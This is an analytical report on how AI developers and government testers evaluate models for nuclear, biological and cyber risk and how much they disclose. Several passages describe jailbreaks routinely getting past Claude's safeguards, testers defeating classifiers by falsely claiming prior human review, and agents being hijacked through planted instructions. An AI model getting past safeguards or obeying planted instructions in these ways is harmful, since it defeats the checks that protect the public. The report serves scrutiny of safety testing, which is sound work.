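At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, reviewers would have to read about 370 flagged conversations to find one harmful one. At 0.01%, they would have to read about two. The published test is consistent with both rates. The true rate may well be close to the bottom of the table, since an excellent classifier would also have raised no false alarms in the test. To show that, Anthropic would need tens of thousands of benign test prompts or a count of false alarms in real use. It was already collecting experience from real use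 when it announced the classifier, but it described that experience without giving figures.

### What happened in real use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company wrote that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts, but that the classifier still performed well.

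Some of the surprises were false alarms, in which the classifier flagged users who were only discussing news from the Middle East, probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing many flagged conversations together, a further step it calls hierarchical summarization. A question about a bombed nuclear plant that might look suspicious on its own looks like ordinary curiosity when hundreds of people ask similar questions in the days after an airstrike.

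The false alarms show the limits of the test. Anthropic had taken the classifier's perfect score on benign prompts as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The classifier then wrongly flagged some real users' conversations about a harmless subject that the synthetic prompts apparently did not cover well. Anthropic acknowledged that synthetic prompts capture such grey areas poorly.

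False alarms do less harm because the second step can clear them before anyone acts on them. That step could also mistakenly clear a real attempt that resembled the news, and Anthropic has not published scores for the two steps combined.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing and did not know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than a test they knew about, because they could not have adapted their prompts to evade or trigger it. But Anthropic does not disclose how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. People trying to sound dangerous may also be easier to catch than people hiding what they want.

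Anthropic's only example of a correct flag in real use involves these employees. It does not describe catching an outside user who wanted help with a weapon, although it might keep such a case private. It also does not estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. That number is hard to estimate in real traffic, because anyone is unlikely to review a conversation the classifier did not flag unless another safeguard flags it.

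It is also unclear what happens to a conversation after the classifier flags it. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) says the classifier can block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Anthropic's post describes a system that monitors conversations and counts discussions of nuclear energy as benign. Blocking can stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it, while monitoring alone lets the answer through and alerts the company. Anthropic contributed to the confusion by warning in the same post that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework.

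### What the scores leave out

None of the three scores measures Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The same filter, with the same scores, could run on a model with no dangerous knowledge or on one that could explain how to build a bomb. About one harmful request in twenty would get past the filter in either case. Those misses would be harmless with the first model, but with the second, safety would depend on whether the model refused to answer. NNSA's unpublished red-teaming results would help an outsider tell which of the two Claude more closely resembles.

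NNSA's help in building the classifier doesn't show whether the agency got anything alarming out of Claude either. Its specialists already know which subjects matter for building a weapon, so they could have written much of the list without questioning a chatbot. Anthropic describes the list as "informed by" the red-teaming, which is compatible with worrying results, reassuring ones or a mixture.

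Outsiders would find it difficult to test the classifier. Anthropic's post mentions no way for users to find out whether monitoring has flagged their conversations. A researcher could ask Claude about weapons and note when it refuses, but a refusal might come from Claude's training rather than the classifier.

### The experts' dispute

Matthew Gault asked outside experts about the classifier for his October 2025 WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. The experts disagreed on whether the classifier had much danger to guard against.

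Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, did not find the models of the time very worrying in most cases, but thought some caution sensible because nobody knew what they would be able to do in five years. A model might, for example, be able to combine information scattered across many physics papers and publications about weapons. Stephenson complained that Anthropic had not described in enough detail the risk it was worried about. Because so much is classified, the public also has to put a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier looks for.

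Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was much more critical. Khlaaf doubted that Claude had ever learned nuclear secrets and questioned what NNSA could conclude from testing a model that hadn't. If such a model gives no dangerous answers, that may be because it has nothing to reveal, so the result doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions. Khlaaf considered a classifier based on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge quite insufficient. Khlaaf also told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to be assuming, without scientific support, that its models would develop nuclear abilities without further training.

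An Anthropic spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work, including the classifier, is about preparing for future risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told WIRED that the agency's expertise put it in a unique position to help deploy tools against nuclear and radiological risks. Smith had made a similar case to Axios in November 2024, calling it a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose such risks. In these replies, neither the spokesperson nor Smith explained how Claude might help someone build a weapon or cited a test result. Stephenson's request therefore remains unanswered, and outsiders cannot know whether classified evidence would refute Khlaaf.

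Khlaaf is right that a clean result is only as good as the questions used in the test. The argument about training data is weaker, because a model might produce something sensitive without having been trained on any secrets. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. A model trained on far more material than Phillips had might do something similar, which is close to the danger Stephenson describes, although a paper design is still far from a weapon.

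The most useful public evidence would come from measuring uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a standard way to measure it for non-experts planning an attack, with publicly available tools as the baseline. It found only limited confirmed increases in risk, mainly for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This gives the sceptics some support where amateurs are concerned, but we can infer little from it about a state's weapons scientists, who start with much more knowledge and might use a model for harder problems.

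Khlaaf also argued that language models make basic mathematical errors, which makes them poorly suited to a science as precise as weapons design. That was a fair point about older models, but frontier models have since become very good at mathematics. Khlaaf's other objection was that partnerships like this one could give largely unregulated companies access to sensitive national security data. In this case, the arrangement seems to have given Anthropic access only to what NNSA had cleared for it.

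In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates for a separate claim about computer security, and that outside experts could not validate its results. The nuclear announcement does include a false-positive rate, though it is based on few prompts, and outside experts cannot validate those results either.

### Sharing the classifier with other developers

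A filter on Claude does not cover other companies' models, so Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. Favaro told WIRED that Anthropic hoped it would become a voluntary industry standard, which would require a small technical investment.

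The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on nuclear and radiological threats. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, publications on how AI could contribute to such threats may create "information and attention hazards", meaning they could give dangerous knowledge to people who want to do harm, or alert them to a possibility they had not considered. The Forum therefore releases material from this work only after experts have carefully reviewed it.

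The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026, is a six-page summary of preliminary research. It covers the security of civilian nuclear sites, not the development of weapons. The Forum based it on workshops held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. The experts at the workshops considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and the sabotage of a nuclear facility that seriously harmed people and the environment.

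Secrecy was one reason for leaving weapons out. The experts pointed out at the start that progress on nuclear risks is difficult without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum concluded that it could avoid this problem by concentrating on the security of facilities and materials, which an attacker would have to get past before building anything. VCDNP (2025) suggests a similar explanation for why the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. Classification had thus steered public research away from weapons, the subject NNSA is best placed to test. This effect comes from nuclear secrecy in general and does not show that NNSA's tests of Claude displaced research others would have published.

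The Frontier Model Forum's experts also doubted that testing AI models should be the priority. Like Anthropic, they saw access to nuclear material as an attacker's main obstacle. In theory, AI could help attackers plan an attack, deceive a facility's staff, or find its weaknesses by piecing together public information. But these abilities would be just as useful against other critical infrastructure, so it is hard to identify specifically nuclear knowledge that a model should not have. The Forum therefore suggested that it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening the facilities' own defences.

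This is a reason to expect less from a nuclear classifier, at least for civilian facilities. Someone planning to break into a nuclear site might ask about guard rotas, delivery schedules or the building's floor plan. A filter designed to recognise requests for help developing weapons could easily miss such questions.

The update contains no test results. The Forum says AI companies find it hard to design good tests or set meaningful risk thresholds without realistic information about threats. It proposes future tests for dangerous nuclear capabilities that don't use sensitive or classified information. Outsiders could in principle review these tests, although the Forum's publication policy would still apply to them. The Forum's discussions with outside experts have been only partly open. VCDNP reports that it and the Forum held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion in December 2025, both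 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The public does not know whether any other developer has adopted Anthropic's classifier. The January update mentions classifiers that "flag keywords" as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account of its own classifier, but does not name any company that uses one. Developers may have shared more in private through the Frontier Model Forum, which has an information-sharing function that covers dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones. NNSA's restrictions on the list of indicators might also discourage a company from announcing that it had received a copy.

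## Published tests of biological and chemical risk as a comparison

Anthropic publishes much more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones, even though it thinks AI could do more to help someone build a biological weapon. Its published biological tests show how much a developer can disclose about a dangerous subject and what outsiders can do with the information.

### A weapons-planning trial with published numbers

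The May 2025 system card has only one paragraph on nuclear risk but a full account of a biological uplift trial. Anthropic recruited outside participants and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

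The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's and got an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and thought an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

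Readers can check the division using the rounded scores, which give 1.68 and 2.52. These are close enough to the published figures for rounding to explain the difference.

A reader can also check the thresholds. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times uplift in this trial, because the control score was 25% and a perfect score would have been only 4 times that. Anthropic also gives an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible to reach, but if it means a score of 80%, a group could have reached it.

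The lower threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. The group had nine people, so it would have reached the threshold if two of them had each scored about 32 points higher.

Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, but doesn't explain what the margins are. If they describe the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine people, the true uplift from Opus 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 times, so the trial could not show that it was below the threshold of 2.8. The range for Sonnet 4 would end at about 2.5, below the threshold. But if the margins are 95% confidence limits for the averages, the range for Sonnet 4 would extend to about 3.0, and the trial could not show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold either. The participants also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably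 less capable than the one Anthropic released.

Other results supported Anthropic's decision to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as reassuring and one above 80% as worrying. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned both models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

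Some of the evidence suggested lower risk. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than an older Claude model. Readers can use all these figures to argue that Anthropic was too cautious or not cautious enough.

### The 2026 system cards

By September 2026, Anthropic already treated its strongest models as able to help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. In that month's system card, Anthropic mainly assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones, and concluded that it could not.

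Much of the evidence came from experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the whole scale, on which 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0.

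The three chemistry ratings average 2, a rating none of the experts gave. If Anthropic had published only the average, nobody outside the company would have known that the experts disagreed. With so few experts, a reader still can't tell whether the third expert was unusually strict, asked harder questions or used the model badly.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability. Opus 4, a much older model, had scored 0.83 on the first task. A change in scoring probably explains its higher score, because Opus 4's 2025 result was the best of five attempts, while Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's only as an "end-to-end" score. Even published results are hard to compare over time if the developer changes the measure.

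Anthropic also used a harmless problem to test skills that could be dangerous elsewhere. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that the model can make up for much of the expertise a generalist lacks. Anthropic could publish this finding without publishing anything about weapons.

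Anthropic released the next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes biological results from the new system card. Anthropic ran a larger exercise, with 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on rare earths. Thirteen of the virus group and 14 of the rare earths group thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

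Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have crossed it. This is a step back from 2025. The planning trial's numerical threshold was flawed, but readers could discover the flaw. The threshold for new weapons is a verbal definition, and Anthropic applies it by weighing many results together because it considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging models this capable. As a result, outsiders can check each number and still not know how Anthropic got from the numbers to its verdict.

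### What Anthropic withholds about biology

Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, chooses which to report, and withholds most of the questions and some of the thresholds and results.

Not every model gets every test. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biological uplift trials that Anthropic had run. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it might skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That card's table of contents lists only automated biological tests. The explanation is reasonable and public. In September, Anthropic also disclosed that it planned to drop a test of whether models can get around the safety checks on DNA orders, because it doubted that the scores meant much in the real world.

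Anthropic redacts its longer safety reports. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the internal version has more detail on three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Only the second is about danger to the public. The notice doesn't mention classified information, so Anthropic evidently withholds a good deal without any law requiring it to.

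Even so, the redacted report has better evidence about safeguards than anything Anthropic has published on its nuclear classifier. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight questions related to chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Anthropic warns that the challenge used earlier filters than the ones it deployed, and that the deployed filters might be easier to beat.

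The reports can also contain bad news. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider would have found this very hard to discover.

A redaction is easier to trust if someone outside the company has seen the redacted text. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used a version of part of the February risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. That review was about AI research, not biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but, as thezvi noted, had not.

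### Outside assessments of the reporting

Because Anthropic publishes its biological evidence, people with no special access can criticise it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critiques the evidence in the September card. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the specialists needed for a new weapon, but objected that the verdict depended too much on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. They were also highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

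Their most specific criticism was about a test in which the model analyses and designs RNA sequences. Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 human participants, who had up to three hours each. The model could use one million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources, so the test might understate what the model can do. The gap is larger at the reviewers' own prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a specialist, which make two to three hours of human work 6 to 15 times as expensive, leaving aside the cost of the model's hardware. Anthropic could answer this criticism by repeating the test with a larger budget. The public can't criticise NNSA's tests this precisely, because it doesn't know what resources the testers or the model had.

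Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines the whole June 2026 card, not just biology. Simula is a Norwegian research institute, and CAISS is its Centre for AI Security and Safety, not the American CAISI. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods or large computing budgets, and others depended on versions of the model that customers can't use. Cards from OpenAI and Google had similar weaknesses, and Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

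Simula also criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic was more candid about biology in the same card. It called its verdict on new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) rates transparency by giving developers a point for each item they disclose adequately. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic only 3 points on the first 18 items, which all concern training data. For most of the missing items, Anthropic says the information is proprietary. The low score shows that commercial secrecy alone can keep a lot from the public, though it does not reflect on Anthropic's biological tests.

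McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It sets out what developers should disclose so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests are, and it includes a reporting template. It mainly covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions. NNSA could disclose some of this about a nuclear-risk test of an AI model without publishing any questions or answers.

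### Five questions for biological and nuclear tests

The table applies the five questions for a reviewable report to two of Anthropic's system cards and to its public statements about NNSA's tests.

| Question | Biology, May 2025 | Biology and chemistry, September 2026 | NNSA's nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model, with which safeguards? | Opus 4 and an early Sonnet 4, without safeguards in the planning trial | Mythos 5.1, with an earlier helpful-only version for most of the experts' work | Claude 3 Sonnet named in 2024, and 3.5 Sonnet made available; later models unnamed, safeguards undisclosed |
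| What method? | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days, grading by Deloitte | Expert ratings on a published scale, a team exercise and automated tests | Red-teaming in a secure environment; no number of questions or hours |
| What threshold? | Uplift of 2.8 and 5 times | 0.80 on the virology tasks; a verbal definition for new weapons | None disclosed for the tests |
| What result, and how uncertain? | 2.53 times for Opus 4, with undefined margins | 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks; the chemistry experts disagreed | Undisclosed |
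| What decision followed? | Stricter safeguards for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4 | Release with strict safeguards, although below the threshold for new weapons | A classifier; no release decision publicly tied to a result |

The biological columns have gaps, but an outsider can see most of them and ask Anthropic to fill them. The nuclear column has only one full answer, which is about the classifier.

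### Secrecy law or a choice by the company

One explanation for the difference is that the law protects nuclear weapons information much more strictly than most biological information. Another is that Anthropic left nuclear testing to the government and saw little reason to publish anything itself.

In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical or nuclear tests of its own and relied on governments for both. By September 2026 it was publishing chemistry experts' ratings, while nuclear risk had disappeared from its system cards. So relying on governments at first did not prevent Anthropic from publishing its own evidence on chemical risk later. Secrecy law may be why it did not do the same for nuclear risk. But Anthropic also argues that materials are the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, which would be another reason for it to give chemistry priority.

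The law restricts what NNSA can publish or share, and it probably also makes it harder for Anthropic to run good tests without NNSA. The company can hire biosecurity specialists to grade a model's answers and publish the scores. But many of the people best qualified to grade answers about nuclear weapons design learned the subject with a security clearance, and they are not allowed to publicly confirm whether an answer is right.

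But the law allows Anthropic to publish more than it has. Uncleared physicists could give Claude difficult problems that require similar skills but have nothing to do with weapons, much as the biologists did with the crop disease. Anthropic could also name the models NNSA has tested or disclose whether the results affected a release, since neither appears to be Restricted Data.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers nuclear threats, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*, so the company is still interested in the subject. It may have an unpublished nuclear assessment, perhaps one based on NNSA's guidance.

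The law therefore explains the missing scores well but only partly explains the lack of in-house tests. The missing model names, thresholds and release decisions look more like a choice by Anthropic, NNSA or both. Anthropic also chooses to withhold some of its biological evidence, so it might well keep some of its nuclear evidence private even if the law allowed it to publish everything.

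## Reports published by government testers

No government has published a report on the tests of Claude for nuclear dangers. But American and British officials have published several reports on other dangers, which show what governments disclose about a named model when the Restricted Data rules do not apply.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In the autumn of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later CAISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. Four weeks after the release, they published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. NNSA was running its secret pilot with Claude in the same months.

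For biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), Claude on its own did much worse than human experts on everything except questions about data tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

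US AISI also gave Claude 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the best of three other models. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Claude solved 36% of the challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and the best of the other models solved 29%. The institutes then tried to get past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI succeeded in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI succeeded routinely. Both governments published these findings, though they were awkward for a company that had volunteered for the test.

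In December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released its o1 model, the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time they did not report on safeguards. o1 solved 18 of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) helped with these tests. NSM-25 had just made the NSA responsible for classified cyber testing, but that role evidently didn't prevent it from contributing to a public report.

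Readers can also compare the two reports. In November, no model scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks. In December, the best of the comparison models scored 46% on a set of challenges that UK AISI described in the same way, although all of those models had been in the November report. Claude's score for improving AI software fell from 57% in November to at most 49% in December. The testers had changed the software that lets a model use tools, because o1 had trouble with it, and this may explain both differences. A score therefore depends on the testers' software as well as the model. If NNSA published one number per model without describing its set-up, outsiders could not tell whether a rise meant a more dangerous model or a better test.

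The biggest omission from both reports is UK AISI's biology findings, which it said it was not publishing "at this time", without giving a reason. Protecting its test questions can't be the only reason, because the same reports include its scores for privately developed hacking challenges. It may have thought that even a score would tell an attacker which model to use, or the developers may have objected. The American biology results come from a test of ordinary research skills, not weapons knowledge. Neither report covers chemical or nuclear weapons.

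The institutes also set no threshold, and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* drew its own conclusions, finding "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results for Claude. Because the institutes had published their methods, anyone who thought this alarmist could check the results and dispute the finding.

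### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's next report on named models came nine months later, after President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. In September, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker.

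Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". The 8% figure is less reassuring than his statement suggests, because it covers one common technique. A year earlier, US AISI had got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using a range of public techniques. American safeguards had probably improved since then, but the two results are not directly comparable.

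In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI gave exact scores on eight benchmarks for Kimi and six other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It also measured how closely Kimi's answers in four languages followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI based its estimate on a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converted the abilities to a points scale on which every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek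 V4 got 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The full table of scores lets a reader see where this verdict comes from.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |
| Software (PortBench, non-public) | 44% | 60% |
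| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 46% | 63% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek V4 is far behind on the first three benchmarks but beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. Outsiders cannot run two of the first three themselves. CAISI built the other, a hacking test, from an existing set of challenges and estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight. If it applied those weights to just these nine benchmarks, the first three would account for half of the result.

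CAISI had good reason to keep some tests private, and it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. A sceptic can still see exactly how much of the conclusion readers must take on trust.

### Whether foreign models got fuller reports

By May 2026, CAISI was reporting on the weaknesses of Chinese models more often and more bluntly than on those of American ones. It had not published a report devoted to an American model since the one on o1, and its new reports included American models mainly for comparison. For example, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking benchmark, more than twice DeepSeek V4's share. GPT-5.5's score matters more to anyone worried about cyberattacks, but CAISI published it only in a report on how far behind a Chinese model was.

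Access may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI can run the models on its own hardware without asking anyone. To test an American model before release, CAISI needs the developer's help, and the developer may want the results kept private. But CAISI published scores for American models already on sale, so its agreements evidently don't forbid all publication. The President's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models is probably the more important reason.

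The 2024 reports on American models are fuller in some respects than the reports on Chinese models. They describe the methods in great detail and include a dedicated set of biology tests. The Kimi and DeepSeek V4 reports have only general science benchmarks, and none of the three reports on Chinese models presents findings on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

CAISI has also published pooled results. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, and some failed much more often than others. CAISI's summary does not name the models, so a customer would learn that the choice of model matters but not which one to choose.

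### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest public evidence that confidential government testing improves safeguards comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which on 12 September 2025 each described flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

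UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards and helpful-only models, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and closed gaps that let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings.

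Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples. Testers could get harmful requests past the company's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

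These accounts are persuasive because companies rarely gain from admitting that outsiders found flaws in their products, and because each fix follows from a particular finding. But the companies chose the examples, and neither published the attacks' success rates before and after the fixes or said how many flaws remained.

As far as either company disclosed, the testing was also confidential but not classified. CAISI and UK AISI could show engineers exactly how an attack worked. NNSA can't share that much with Anthropic, so Anthropic may be unable to make the same quick repairs when the flaw itself is a nuclear secret.

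Companies often make no visible response to published findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and other organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific, proportionate fix that the company had publicly credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it. The September 2025 examples are therefore good evidence that government testing can lead to fixes, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often it does.

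### More than 40 evaluations, five reports

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave US AISI access to the companies' models before and after release, but the text of the agreements remained undisclosed, according to the training company AI CERTs. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. The public cannot see what the new terms allow CAISI to publish.

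On 5 May 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for classified testing. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements are also missing from NIST's list of CAISI news, although the list includes the DeepSeek V4 report from four days earlier.

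By the time of the announcement, CAISI and its predecessor had published five reports on named models.

| Published | Models tested | Main security results | Biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Hacking, jailbreaks | American biology results; British ones withheld |
| December 2024 | o1 | Hacking | American biology results; British ones withheld |
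| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Hacking, jailbreaks, agent hijacking | No weapons-related findings in NIST's summary |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking | General science only |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | General science only |

The public has seen five reports from more than 40 evaluations, or fewer than one in eight. The true share may be lower. NIST gave the total while describing what its agreements with developers make possible, and CAISI needs no agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. If the total covers only tests under the agreements, only two of the five reports count, and the share is fewer than one in twenty.

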